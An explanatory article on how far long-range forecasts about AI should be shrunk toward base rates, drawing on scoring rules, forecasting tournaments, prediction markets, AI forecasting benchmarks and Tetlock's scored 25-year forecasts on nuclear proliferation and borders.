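# How Long-Range Forecasts About AI Should Move Toward Base Rates

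## What forecast skill, base rates and horizons are

Long-range AI forecasting means estimating, years or decades ahead, what AI systems will be able to do and when. Researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters publish these estimates, often as probabilities, and readers have to decide how much to trust them.

Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance that AI systems will reach some milestone within ten years, such as running a large company without human help. A listener with no special knowledge could adopt the 80%, or could look up how often comparable milestones arrived within ten years, find that (say) one in four did, and settle on a probability between 25% and 80%. How far to move from 80% toward 25% depends on how much expert knowledge has improved ten-year forecasts in the past.

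### Two kinds of horizon

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a forecaster assigns to an event with a clear outcome, meaning it either happens by a stated date or doesn't. The forecast horizon is the time between making the forecast and learning the outcome. In the company example, that is ten years, or less if the milestone is reached early.

People who follow AI more often see the word "horizon" used in an unrelated sense. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, times skilled people on software tasks, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each system's chance of success to the time the people took. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's 50% METR time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Its METR time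 horizon is about 4 minutes, so it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 4 minutes. The number measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a system works on its own. AI systems typically finish such tasks several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

One forecast can involve both horizons. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted how long the longest METR time horizon would be at the end of that year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the median guess as 24 hours. The forecast horizon was eleven and a half months, and the 24 hours was the length of a task. Such a forecast can be hard to settle because the measurements are rough. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence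 interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR now marks any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, drew the underlying distinction between what a forecaster knows about the case at hand and what the forecaster knows about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the first includes the author, style and plot, and the second is how novels usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky thought people rely far too heavily on the case at hand. An editor who finds a manuscript better than 95% of others will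 probably predict sales in the top 5%, but would admit that sales are highly unpredictable. The best prediction lies between the editor's impression and the average for books of that type, and it should be closer to the average when sales are less predictable. If impressions had no connection with sales, the editor should predict the same figure for every book.

Choosing the class is hard because the novel belongs with other books by its author, with books on its topic, and with hardcover novels in general. A broad class has many cases, but they may be too mixed to be informative, while a narrow class has closer matches but fewer of them, and the new case may fall outside anything seen before. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that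 treat probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency. Statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, according to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, but they cannot settle it for a single event.

An AI milestone is usually a single event. Kahneman and Tversky considered predicting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia an essentially unique problem, and they held that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant data because the outcomes lie in the distant future. Their remedy, where one exists, is to predict a quantity that can be compared across cases. For instance, development projects in different technologies differ too much to compare by cost, but the percentage by which each went over budget is comparable. For AI, possible sources of base rates range from the record of past technology predictions to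 the recent pace of AI progress, and they can give very different numbers.

### Scoring a probability

A single 80% forecast cannot be right or wrong, because an 80% chance allows for the event not happening. Scoring rules instead give each forecast a penalty and average the penalties over many forecasts.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score for weather forecasts. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) defines it as a sum of the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so the original scores are twice as large as those in common use today.

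The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An 80% forecast scores −ln(0.8) = 0.22 if the event happens and −ln(0.2) = 1.61 if it doesn't.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, event doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
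| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The Brier and log scores differ most on confident forecasts that turn out wrong. Raising a forecast from 80% to 99% for an event that then fails to happen increases the Brier score by about half and nearly triples the log score. A forecaster who states 100% and is wrong gets an infinite log score, which MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play. The log score also penalises small errors more near 0% and 100%. By MacKay's formula, its penalty for a slight misjudgement is about 25 times as large when the true chance is 1% as when it is 50%, whereas the Brier score's penalty is the same in both cases.

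Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Jolliffe and Stephenson show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that scoring by the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, is not proper. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely expects a gap of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 if they forecast 80%, but only 0.20 if they forecast 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

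A raw score means little without something to compare it with. The skill score is 1 − B/B_ref, where B is the forecaster's average score and B_ref is the score of a simple baseline. It is 0 for a forecaster who matches the baseline, 1 for a perfect one, and negative for one who does worse than the baseline. Brier's paper contains ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, and a baseline forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The skill score is 1 − 0.19/0.42 = 0.55, so the forecaster removed a little over half of the baseline's error.

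A forecaster's measured skill depends on the baseline. On the halved scale, always saying 30% in Brier's example scores 0.21 and always saying 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster who scores 0.23 has skill relative to the 50% baseline but not the 30% one. Jolliffe and Stephenson conclude that there is no unique absolute benchmark for skill. MacKay makes a related point about comparing forecasters who answered different questions. Always forecasting the base rate scores 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten, so a forecaster can get a low average score on questions about rare events without having any skill.

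### What goes into a Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that an average Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the share of events that happened. It depends only on the questions, so no forecaster can change it. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Resolution is how much the event frequency varies across the different probabilities a forecaster states, which *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) expresses as a variance.

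An imaginary forecaster gives probabilities for 100 events, 30 of which happen. The forecaster says 80% for 25 of them, and 15 of those happen. For the other 75 the forecaster says 20%, and again 15 happen. Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 20% group is perfectly calibrated, but events in the 80% group happened only 60% of the time, which adds a calibration penalty of 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. Resolution is 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.3)² + 0.75 × (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.03. The Brier score is 0.21 + 0.01 − 0.03 = 0.19, and the skill score against the base rate is about 0.10. If the forecaster had said 60% instead of 80%, the Brier score would have been 0.18 and the skill score 0.14. The whole gain would have come from moving those forecasts toward the base rate of 30%, with no new information about any event.

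A forecaster who always states the base rate r is perfectly calibrated, because events happen r of the time, but has zero resolution, because the forecast is the same for every event. The average Brier score therefore equals the uncertainty term, r(1 − r), which is 0.09 for a base rate of 10%, 0.21 for 30%, and at most 0.25, for 50%. By the test in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error, which is equivalent to scoring below r(1 − r).

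MacKay describes any departure from the base rate as a stake. Departures add their average square to the forecaster's average squared error, and subtract twice the average product of the departure and the outcome's difference from the base rate. For the imaginary forecaster above, they added 0.07 and subtracted 0.09, reducing the error from the base rate's 0.21 to 0.19. If the departures tend to be in the opposite direction from the outcomes, MacKay advises stating the historical frequency instead.

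The ceiling of 0.25 holds only if r is the actual frequency for the questions being forecast. A forecaster who always says p scores r(1 − r) + (p − r)² on average, so small errors in the base rate have little effect. In Brier's rain example, saying 20% every time when the frequency was 30% raises the score only from 0.21 to 0.22. A base rate from the wrong reference class can do much more damage. Someone who always says 3% about events that happen 60% of the time scores about 0.56, much worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. Advice to AI forecasters to respect the base rate has to address this problem, because people who argue that AI will bring unprecedented change are claiming that past frequencies come from the wrong class.

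### How chances build up over time

For events that could happen in any year, the base rate depends on the length of the window. The hazard rate is the chance that an event occurs in a given period if it has not occurred before. If the hazard rate is f in every period, the chance of no event in T periods is (1 − f)^T, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^T

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use nuclear war to illustrate how risk accumulates over time. A 1% chance each year gives a 63.4% chance over a century, provided the yearly chance stays constant and the years are independent. People who add up the yearly chances wrongly get 100%, and people who average them wrongly get 1%. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people tend to underestimate how fast risk accumulates. If the yearly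 chance changes, the chance over the whole period is 1 minus the product of each year's chance that nothing happens.

A listener can also use the formula to convert the expert's 80% into a yearly rate, which is sometimes easier to compare with history. A constant hazard of about 15% a year produces 80% in ten years. If the reference class instead suggests 3% a year, the base rate is 26% for ten years, 53% for twenty-five and 78% for fifty.

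"Reverting to the base rate" therefore rarely means reverting to 0% or to 50%. A base rate of 0% is right only for things that cannot happen, and 50% is right only by coincidence, even for a forecaster who feels ignorant. With a 3% annual hazard, 50% fits a window of about 23 years. Moving toward the base rate can also raise a forecast. On these figures, an expert who gives the milestone a 40% chance within fifty years would have to raise that estimate. For a quantity that has been growing steadily, the sensible default may be continued growth. METR time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and Cotra calculated that this trend alone implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, about four times the longest measured when she made her forecast.

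Two claims can be tested. The first is that forecasters' skill against a sensible baseline declines as the forecast horizon h grows. The second is that forecasts should therefore shrink toward the base rate, keeping a share w(h) of their original distance from it that falls as h increases.

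## How accuracy falls over days, months and the first few years

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts. He asked for probabilities of political and economic outcomes, many of them one to five years ahead, and compared their accuracy with that of simple rules, such as stating the base rate or assuming that a recent trend would continue. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts had difficulty beating these rules and that specialists did no better than people forecasting outside their own field. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy approached chance for forecasts around five years ahead.

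Tetlock's experts were also overconfident. Overconfidence is a forecaster's average stated confidence minus the share of forecasts that turn out right, so someone who is 80% sure on average and right 70% of the time is overconfident by 10 points. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that Tetlock's experts were overconfident by 12 points on average. The figure was above 20 points for specialists forecasting long-term outcomes in their own field, and about 3 points for people forecasting short-term outcomes outside theirs. Those two groups differ in both expertise and forecast horizon, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the horizon alone. The experts had little chance to improve, since they had no training in probability, no reward for accuracy and no prompt feedback.

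### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock and his colleagues supplied all three in the Good Judgment Project, their entry in a tournament that began in 2011. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored the tournament. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events, updated them whenever they liked, and saw their Brier scores on a leaderboard. After two years the project was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the four competing groups.

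In its fourth-year report to IARPA, the project plotted accuracy against the number of days left before a question closed, using forecasts from years two to four. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). If each event that happened is paired with each event that didn't, AUC is the share of pairs in which the forecaster gave the higher probability to the event that happened. For example, if a forecaster gave 70% and 40% to two events that happened, and 60%, 20% and 10% to three that didn't, five of the six pairs are in the right order (only the 40% and 60% pair is wrong), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

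An AUC of 1 means perfect ordering, and guessing gives about 0.5. A forecaster who states the same base rate for every question also gets 0.5, because every pair is a tie and a tie counts as half. AUC measures how well people can tell likely events from unlikely ones, which is close to what resolution measures. It ignores calibration, so it cannot show whether they are overconfident. If the forecaster in the example halved every probability, the AUC would still be 0.83.

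About 375 days before questions closed, regular forecasters scored roughly 0.5, which on this measure means their forecasts contained almost no information beyond the base rate. Superforecasters, the project's name for its most accurate participants, scored well above that and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125 days. Both groups scored close to 1 just before closing.

The superforecasters' flat line is compatible with skill that lasts several years, but the data stop at about one year, and only a minority of the questions can have contributed to the earliest part of the curve. In the tournament's first three years, questions stayed open for 114 days on average and 549 at most, so the points at 375 and 125 days come partly from different questions.

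Moore and colleagues studied calibration in the same tournament. They analysed 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions by 2,860 people over three years, leaving out the superforecasters. On average the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 points. Confidence and accuracy both rose as a question neared its close, and the gap between them stayed small, so the forecasters were already making some allowance for the forecast horizon.

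Their most extreme forecasts were the exception. People claimed complete certainty in 7.8% of forecasts and were right in only 84% of them, whereas forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. Forecasts above 95% did especially badly when people made them early in a question. Moore and colleagues measured time as a percentage of each question's duration, so "early" could mean a few weeks before the close or more than a year. An hour of training, which included advice to look up how often similar events had happened, cut overconfidence from 4.3 points to 2.0 among people working alone and from 2.8 to 0.7 among those in teams. The effect lasted through the forecasting year.

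### Why forecasts seem to improve near a deadline

Many tournament questions are about whether something will happen by a certain date, such as IARPA's question on whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. These questions get easier as the date approaches, even for a forecaster who learns nothing about the causes of the event.

Suppose a forecaster is predicting whether an earthquake above a certain size will strike a region within the next 365 days, and the hazard rate is 0.2% a day. The forecaster knows this rate and hears about any earthquake when it happens, but can't tell when the next one will come. With d days left and no earthquake so far, the correct forecast is 1 − 0.998^d. If an earthquake has already happened, it is 100%.

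| Days left | Chance that it has already happened | Forecast if it hasn't | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 0% | 52% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 41% | 18% | 0.09 |
| 30 | 49% | 6% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 52% | 0.2% | 0.001 |

The expected score in each row is the chance that the earthquake hasn't happened yet, multiplied by q(1 − q), where q is the forecast in the third column. It falls from 0.25 to almost zero even though the forecaster's knowledge of earthquakes doesn't change. The score falls because the period still in doubt gets shorter and more of the outcome is already known.

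One way to remove this effect is to compare the forecaster with a baseline that uses the same information. A baseline that applies the 0.2% daily rate to the days remaining, and accounts for any earthquake that has already struck, gets the same scores as the forecaster, so the forecaster's skill score is 0 on every day of the year. Against a baseline that stays at 52% all year, the forecaster would look very skilled by December. Another way is to keep the window the same length and change only the date of the forecast, for example by asking in January, June and November whether an earthquake will strike in December.

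This artefact probably accounts for part of the rise in the Good Judgment Project's curve. It also complicates Moore and colleagues' finding that the average Brier score improved from 0.14 in the last week of a question to 0.10 on the last day. They acknowledge that forecasters may gain no information beyond the passage of time. The artefact is a weaker explanation for the difference between superforecasters and regular forecasters at 375 days, because both groups faced the same deadlines.

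The choice of questions also affects the curve. Accuracy would be a flat line both for questions about whether the Sun will exist in ten years, which forecasters would get right at any horizon, and for coin tosses, which they couldn't predict better than chance even a minute ahead. IARPA left out events that it considered less than 10% or more than 90% likely, and it wanted questions that would mostly resolve within a year. The project's curve therefore describes hard questions about geopolitics, and a set with more easy questions could produce a higher curve with a different slope.

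### Decay within a question and between questions

Hobbyists have left a longer record than the tournament did. Metaculus is a forecasting website whose questions have detailed rules for deciding the outcome, and PredictionBook lets users record predictions on anything they like. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav examined how accuracy varied with forecast horizon, from a day to ten years, in about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook. The Metaculus figures are the community's combined forecast at successive times, and the PredictionBook figures are individual forecasts.

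niplav separates three comparisons that are easy to confuse and illustrates them with two weather questions. One is whether it will rain tomorrow, and the other is whether the average temperature in a week will be above 20°C. Neither event happens. For rain, one person says 30% a full day ahead and another says 10% ten hours later. For the temperature, the same two people say 95% and then 60%.

- Within each question, the later forecast is better. The Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.01 for rain and from 0.90 to 0.36 for temperature.
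- Between questions, the average score is 0.05 for tomorrow's rain and 0.63 for next week's temperature, so the question with the shorter forecast horizon has the better score.
- Between forecasts, all four scores go into one pool, and each is compared with its own forecast horizon.

In this example all three comparisons show accuracy falling with the forecast horizon, but in the real data they disagreed. Within a question, later forecasts were generally more accurate on both sites. When all forecasts were pooled, the correlation between Brier score and horizon was only 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. Between questions the correlations were −0.01 and −0.05, so questions with longer horizons got slightly better scores, if there was any difference at all.

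niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance, and the answer depended almost entirely on which curve he fitted. For pooled PredictionBook forecasts, one type of curve gave 18 years and another gave 75 days. Within questions the average estimates ranged from about four years to 10²¹ years. The data are too noisy, and contain too few distant forecasts, to locate such a point.

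A 2021 analysis by Charles Dillon, which niplav cites, also found that longer-range forecasts scored better. It used 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts by 1,846 people. The right-hand column below shows what an 80% forecast becomes after a correction fitted to half of the forecasts by people who had made at least 25.

| Forecast horizon | Number of forecasts | Average Brier score | An 80% forecast after correction |
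|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 74% |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 62% |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 63% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 58% |

The Brier scores improve for more distant events, most likely because the questions differ, not because people see five years ahead better than one. People gave more extreme probabilities to distant events, which suggests that many of those questions were easier. A larger share of unlikely events among the long-range questions could also have lowered the average score. If 17% of events happen, for example, always forecasting 17% scores 0.14.

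The correction in the last column points the other way. Events happened less often than people had forecast, and the shortfall was larger for forecasts more than a year ahead. Many of the questions asked whether a specific event would happen, and people seem reluctant to give a low probability to a plausible story that has years left to come true. The shortfall also appeared in Metaculus's combined forecasts, where the average Brier score was 0.151 for questions less than a year from resolution and about 0.17 for more distant ones. These forecasts should move toward "no" rather than toward 50%. A sensible default for a yes-or-no question on Metaculus in late 2019 was about 29%.

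The corrected percentages are rough. Dillon's correction, when applied to the other half of the forecasts, gave well-calibrated results only for horizons under one year. The 1,369 forecasts also cover the same few years, so one surprise such as the pandemic could have made many of them less accurate at once.

### What market prices show

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents is roughly a 70% forecast. Prices are often too close to 50 cents, with contracts on likely events costing too little and those on unlikely events costing too much. This is called the favourite–longshot bias.

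*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) found that market prices were too close to 50 cents, and that this bias was stronger for trades made more than 100 days before a market expired than for later ones. The paper used 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a site that has since closed. The markets lasted from 27 to 649 days. Overall, events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%.

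Their explanation is that traders dislike tying up money. Suppose traders value $1.10 at expiry the same as $1 today. Buying a contract at 80 cents is then worthwhile only if they think the event is more than 88% likely (0.80 × 1.1). Betting against it costs 20 cents, which is worthwhile only if they think the event is less than 78% likely (1 − 0.20 × 1.1). Traders whose estimates fall between 78% and 88% stay out. Most of them think the contract is underpriced, and without their buying, the price tends to drift down toward 50 cents. This range widens as the time to expiry grows.

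Arbitrage might not remove the bias. Buying every contract above 50 cents and selling every one below would have returned 9.55% in the second half of Page and Clemen's data, but a trader who discounted future money by 25% would have gained nothing. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports an experiment in which lengthening the wait from four days to two years moved final prices only 0.72 percentage points further from the true probabilities. The paper puts Page and Clemen's bias at horizons beyond 100 days at 4.7 to 10.9 points, so tied-up money may be only one of several causes.

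Recent data cover far more trades but mostly short periods. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined 46,282 contracts on Kalshi, a US exchange. The average gap between price and outcome shrank each day over the last ten days and fell steeply on the final day. The favourite–longshot bias, however, was about as strong on the closing day as ten days earlier. Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money. Accuracy can therefore improve as an event approaches without a similar improvement in calibration.

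Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, a larger exchange that runs on a blockchain. Le measures calibration with a slope b in

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). When a is zero, b = 1 means that prices are well calibrated, b above 1 means they are too close to 50%, and b below 1 means they are too extreme. On Kalshi the average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 for trades more than a month ahead. With a slope of 1.32, a price of 70 cents corresponds to an event that happens about 75% of the time.

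The subject made as much difference as the forecast horizon. Political prices were too close to 50% at nearly every horizon, and a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before closing corresponded to a probability of about 83%. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days. Entertainment prices did not follow the general pattern, with a slope of 0.96 beyond a month. Le estimates that about half of the raw variation in slopes is noise. Le also groups all trades more than a month ahead together, so the results cannot distinguish two months from two years.

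At long horizons, individual forecasters and market prices thus tend to err in opposite directions. Individuals give too much probability to striking events, and the least experienced are too confident overall, whereas market prices stay too close to 50%. Pulling the market price for a distant event toward 50% would usually make it less accurate. If anything, the price needs extremizing (moving away from 50%), which for an unlikely event also brings it closer to a low base rate.

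The events a market lists also affect its score. *Empirical Calibration of Polymarket* gives a score of 0.042 for prices 30 days before resolution. If 5% of the events happened, forecasting 5% for every event would score 0.048, which is only slightly worse. The paper also notes that Polymarket lists events it expects to attract trading, which may be easier to forecast than others.

### AI systems as forecasters

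AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people, at least over weeks and months. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters on the same questions. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading systems had probably caught up.

Metaculus runs a separate contest between AI systems and ten professional forecasters. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals beat the ten best AI systems by 1.25 points per question in early 2026, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.247). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that an AI system came 33rd among 1,130 people in an open Metaculus contest, but also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the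 questions.

Both results mostly concern short forecast horizons, and neither shows how accuracy changed with the horizon. In the Metaculus contest, 173 AI systems answered 297 scored questions. The contest opened on 7 January and covered events resolving between January and May 2026, so no forecast was for more than about five months ahead.

There is also a dispute about how the systems reach their forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, objects that some of ForecastBench's market questions can be answered from sports databases and climate records. It also cites evidence that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. A system that copies a market would have the market's accuracy, but also its bias toward 50% on distant events. The objection matters most for long-range questions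 about AI, because there may be no liquid market to copy and no database to consult.

No system released in 2026 can yet have a record of forecasts two years ahead. Researchers could ask a system to forecast past events as if from an earlier date, but its training text may describe what happened, so a good score might reflect memory rather than foresight.

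## What forecasts made 10 and 25 years ahead achieved

Few people have waited the 25 years needed to score 25-year forecasts. The best data come from a sideline of Tetlock's research on political experts. In 1988 he asked 13 people for probabilities of events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and in 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people. He and his colleagues scored the answers in 2022.

### The questions and the scores

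Both groups forecast nuclear proliferation by estimating the chance that each of 21 entities, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within each period and prove it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a region would break away from a country or a border between neighbours would move. Tetlock and colleagues picked slow-changing topics to give forecasters a fair chance. They wanted questions that were neither impossible, such as who will be US president in 25 years, nor answerable without expertise, such as whether Iceland is likely to build a bomb.

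Tetlock's study defined experts as people who had worked or written on the topic. There were 15 proliferation experts over the two survey years and nine border experts, and the rest were well-educated generalists. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock had asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years, so these three countries produced five "yes" outcomes among the 42 proliferation questions at 25 years. Borders changed in nine of the 40 cases.

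The table gives average Brier scores for the forecasters and two baselines. The no-change baseline assigns every event a probability of 0%. The hindsight base rate assigns every event a probability equal to the share of events that happened. No one could have known that share in 1988 or 1997, so this baseline is hard to beat. The last two columns give skill scores against the hindsight base rate, calculated from the rounded Brier scores.

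| Topic and forecast horizon | Events that happened | No-change | Hindsight base rate | Non-experts | Experts | Skill, non-experts | Skill, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
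| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Forecasters beat the hindsight base rate on both proliferation and borders at 10 and 25 years. At 25 years, the proliferation experts still had half as much error as the base rate. On borders, forecasters had about a third less error than the base rate at 10 years, but only about an eighth less at 25 years.

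The five-year proliferation row is weak evidence of the experts' skill. Only one of the 42 events happened within five years (Pakistan's tests, for the 1997 group), and the scores are so small that rounding errors are large by comparison. The experts' true skill in that row could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.35.

Raw Brier scores make the decline look worse than it was. On border questions, the forecasters' error rose from 0.06 at 5 years to 0.15 at 25, but the hindsight base rate's error also rose, from 0.09 to 0.17, because more borders had changed and the outcomes were harder to predict. Forecasters who had kept their five-year skill would still have scored about 0.11 at 25 years, so a little over half of the increase in error came from harder questions and the rest from lost skill.

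The two topics still differed after allowing for this. The base rate's error rose by about 0.08 between 5 and 25 years for both topics, but the forecasters' error grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell faster on borders, the topic where expertise gave no advantage.

### Where the experts' advantage came from

The proliferation experts were better than the non-experts at telling likely cases from unlikely ones, and were not just predicting proliferation more often. When a country went nuclear within 25 years, the experts had given that outcome a 72% chance on average, and the non-experts 52%. For countries that didn't, the averages were 9% and 13%. When experts put the chance above 50%, the event failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

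Unlike experts on nuclear proliferation, experts on borders had no advantage over non-experts. They gave an average probability of 37% to border changes that happened within 25 years, and non-experts gave 41%. Both gave 14% to changes that didn't happen. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political scientists have no comparable theory of when borders move.

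Three countries provide little evidence for these conclusions. Pakistan's tests account for five of the ten "yes" outcomes in the proliferation data, because they count at 10 and 25 years for the 1988 group and at all three horizons for the 1997 group. The experts' lead over non-experts was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test treated 126 combinations of question and horizon as independent observations, even though many depend on the same event.

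### Would shrinkage have helped?

Calibration error averaged only 0.002 to 0.003 across the three horizons for everyone, so moving all the forecasts toward the base rate by the same proportion could have gained almost nothing. At 25 years alone, though, the forecasts were somewhat too spread out.

The published averages and standard deviations are enough to work out the best straight-line correction, meaning the share of each forecast's distance from the group average that was worth keeping. If r is the share of events that happened, the formula is

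share to keep = r(1 − r) × (average forecast for events that happened − average forecast for those that didn't) ÷ variance of the forecasts

For non-experts forecasting borders 25 years ahead, r(1 − r) is 0.174, the averages are 0.41 and 0.14, and the variance is 0.068. The share to keep is 0.174 × 0.27 ÷ 0.068, or about 0.69. It is 0.72 for border experts, 0.69 for proliferation non-experts and 0.85 for proliferation experts. At ten years, the shares for all four groups are between about 0.96 and 1.14, so their forecasts needed no shrinkage. The five-year shares range from 0.6 to 1.35, but that variation is mostly noise.

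Even at 25 years, shrinking non-experts' forecasts about borders toward base rates would have cut their Brier score only from 0.149 to 0.142. That small gain also relies on a correction chosen after seeing the results. The forecasters had already done most of the shrinking themselves by giving low probabilities to nearly everything.

The forecasters did less well on the log score. For borders at 25 years, the hindsight base rate scored about 0.53 and both groups of forecasters scored 0.51, so their error was only about 4% lower. They had given a 0% chance to some changes that did happen, which the log score penalizes heavily.

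The answer scale was partly responsible, because forecasters could choose only multiples of 10% and were told to round down to 0% if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. Zeros made up 65% of all answers, and Tetlock and colleagues had to replace them with 1% to avoid infinite scores.

### Stretching a forecast from 5 years to 25

Average forecasts rose by 4 percentage points from the 5-year to the 10-year horizon and by another 8 from the 10-year to the 25-year horizon. Tetlock and colleagues compared these increases with what a constant risk would imply. If the risk is constant, someone who gives an event a 20% chance of happening within 5 years should give it 36% within 10 and 67% within 25.

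People's answers differed from the formula by 8 percentage points on average, and from simple addition (20%, 40%, 100%) by 10. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts more slowly than the formula implied. Proliferation experts' answers were closest to the formula.

Tetlock and colleagues think people were anchored on their first answer. They also consider whether the risk changed over time, but reject that explanation for 1997–2022. The border results suggest that the slow adjustment was reasonable, whatever caused it. Borders changed in 10% of cases within five years. At that rate, they would have changed in 19% of cases within 10 years and 41% within 25, but the actual figures were 13% and 23%.

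One likely reason is that some borders were much riskier than others, and the riskiest changed early, leaving the stable ones. The same logic applies to a single forecast when the forecaster doesn't know how high the risk is. Suppose they think a border is equally likely to have a five-year risk of 40% or of zero. Their five-year forecast is 20%, and compounding that over 25 years gives 67%. But their 25-year forecast should be only 46%, because every quiet year makes the zero-risk possibility more likely. So for someone unsure of the yearly rate, the compounding formula gives an upper limit, unless they expect the risk to rise.

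### Combining the forecasters

The average of several people's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's at every horizon, and averaging helped most at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues also tried the Regularized Bayesian Aggregator, which starts from the base rate and uses how far each forecaster has moved from it. If the base rate is 10% and several people with different evidence each forecast 30%, their combined evidence may justify a forecast above 30%, but a plain average would still be 30%.

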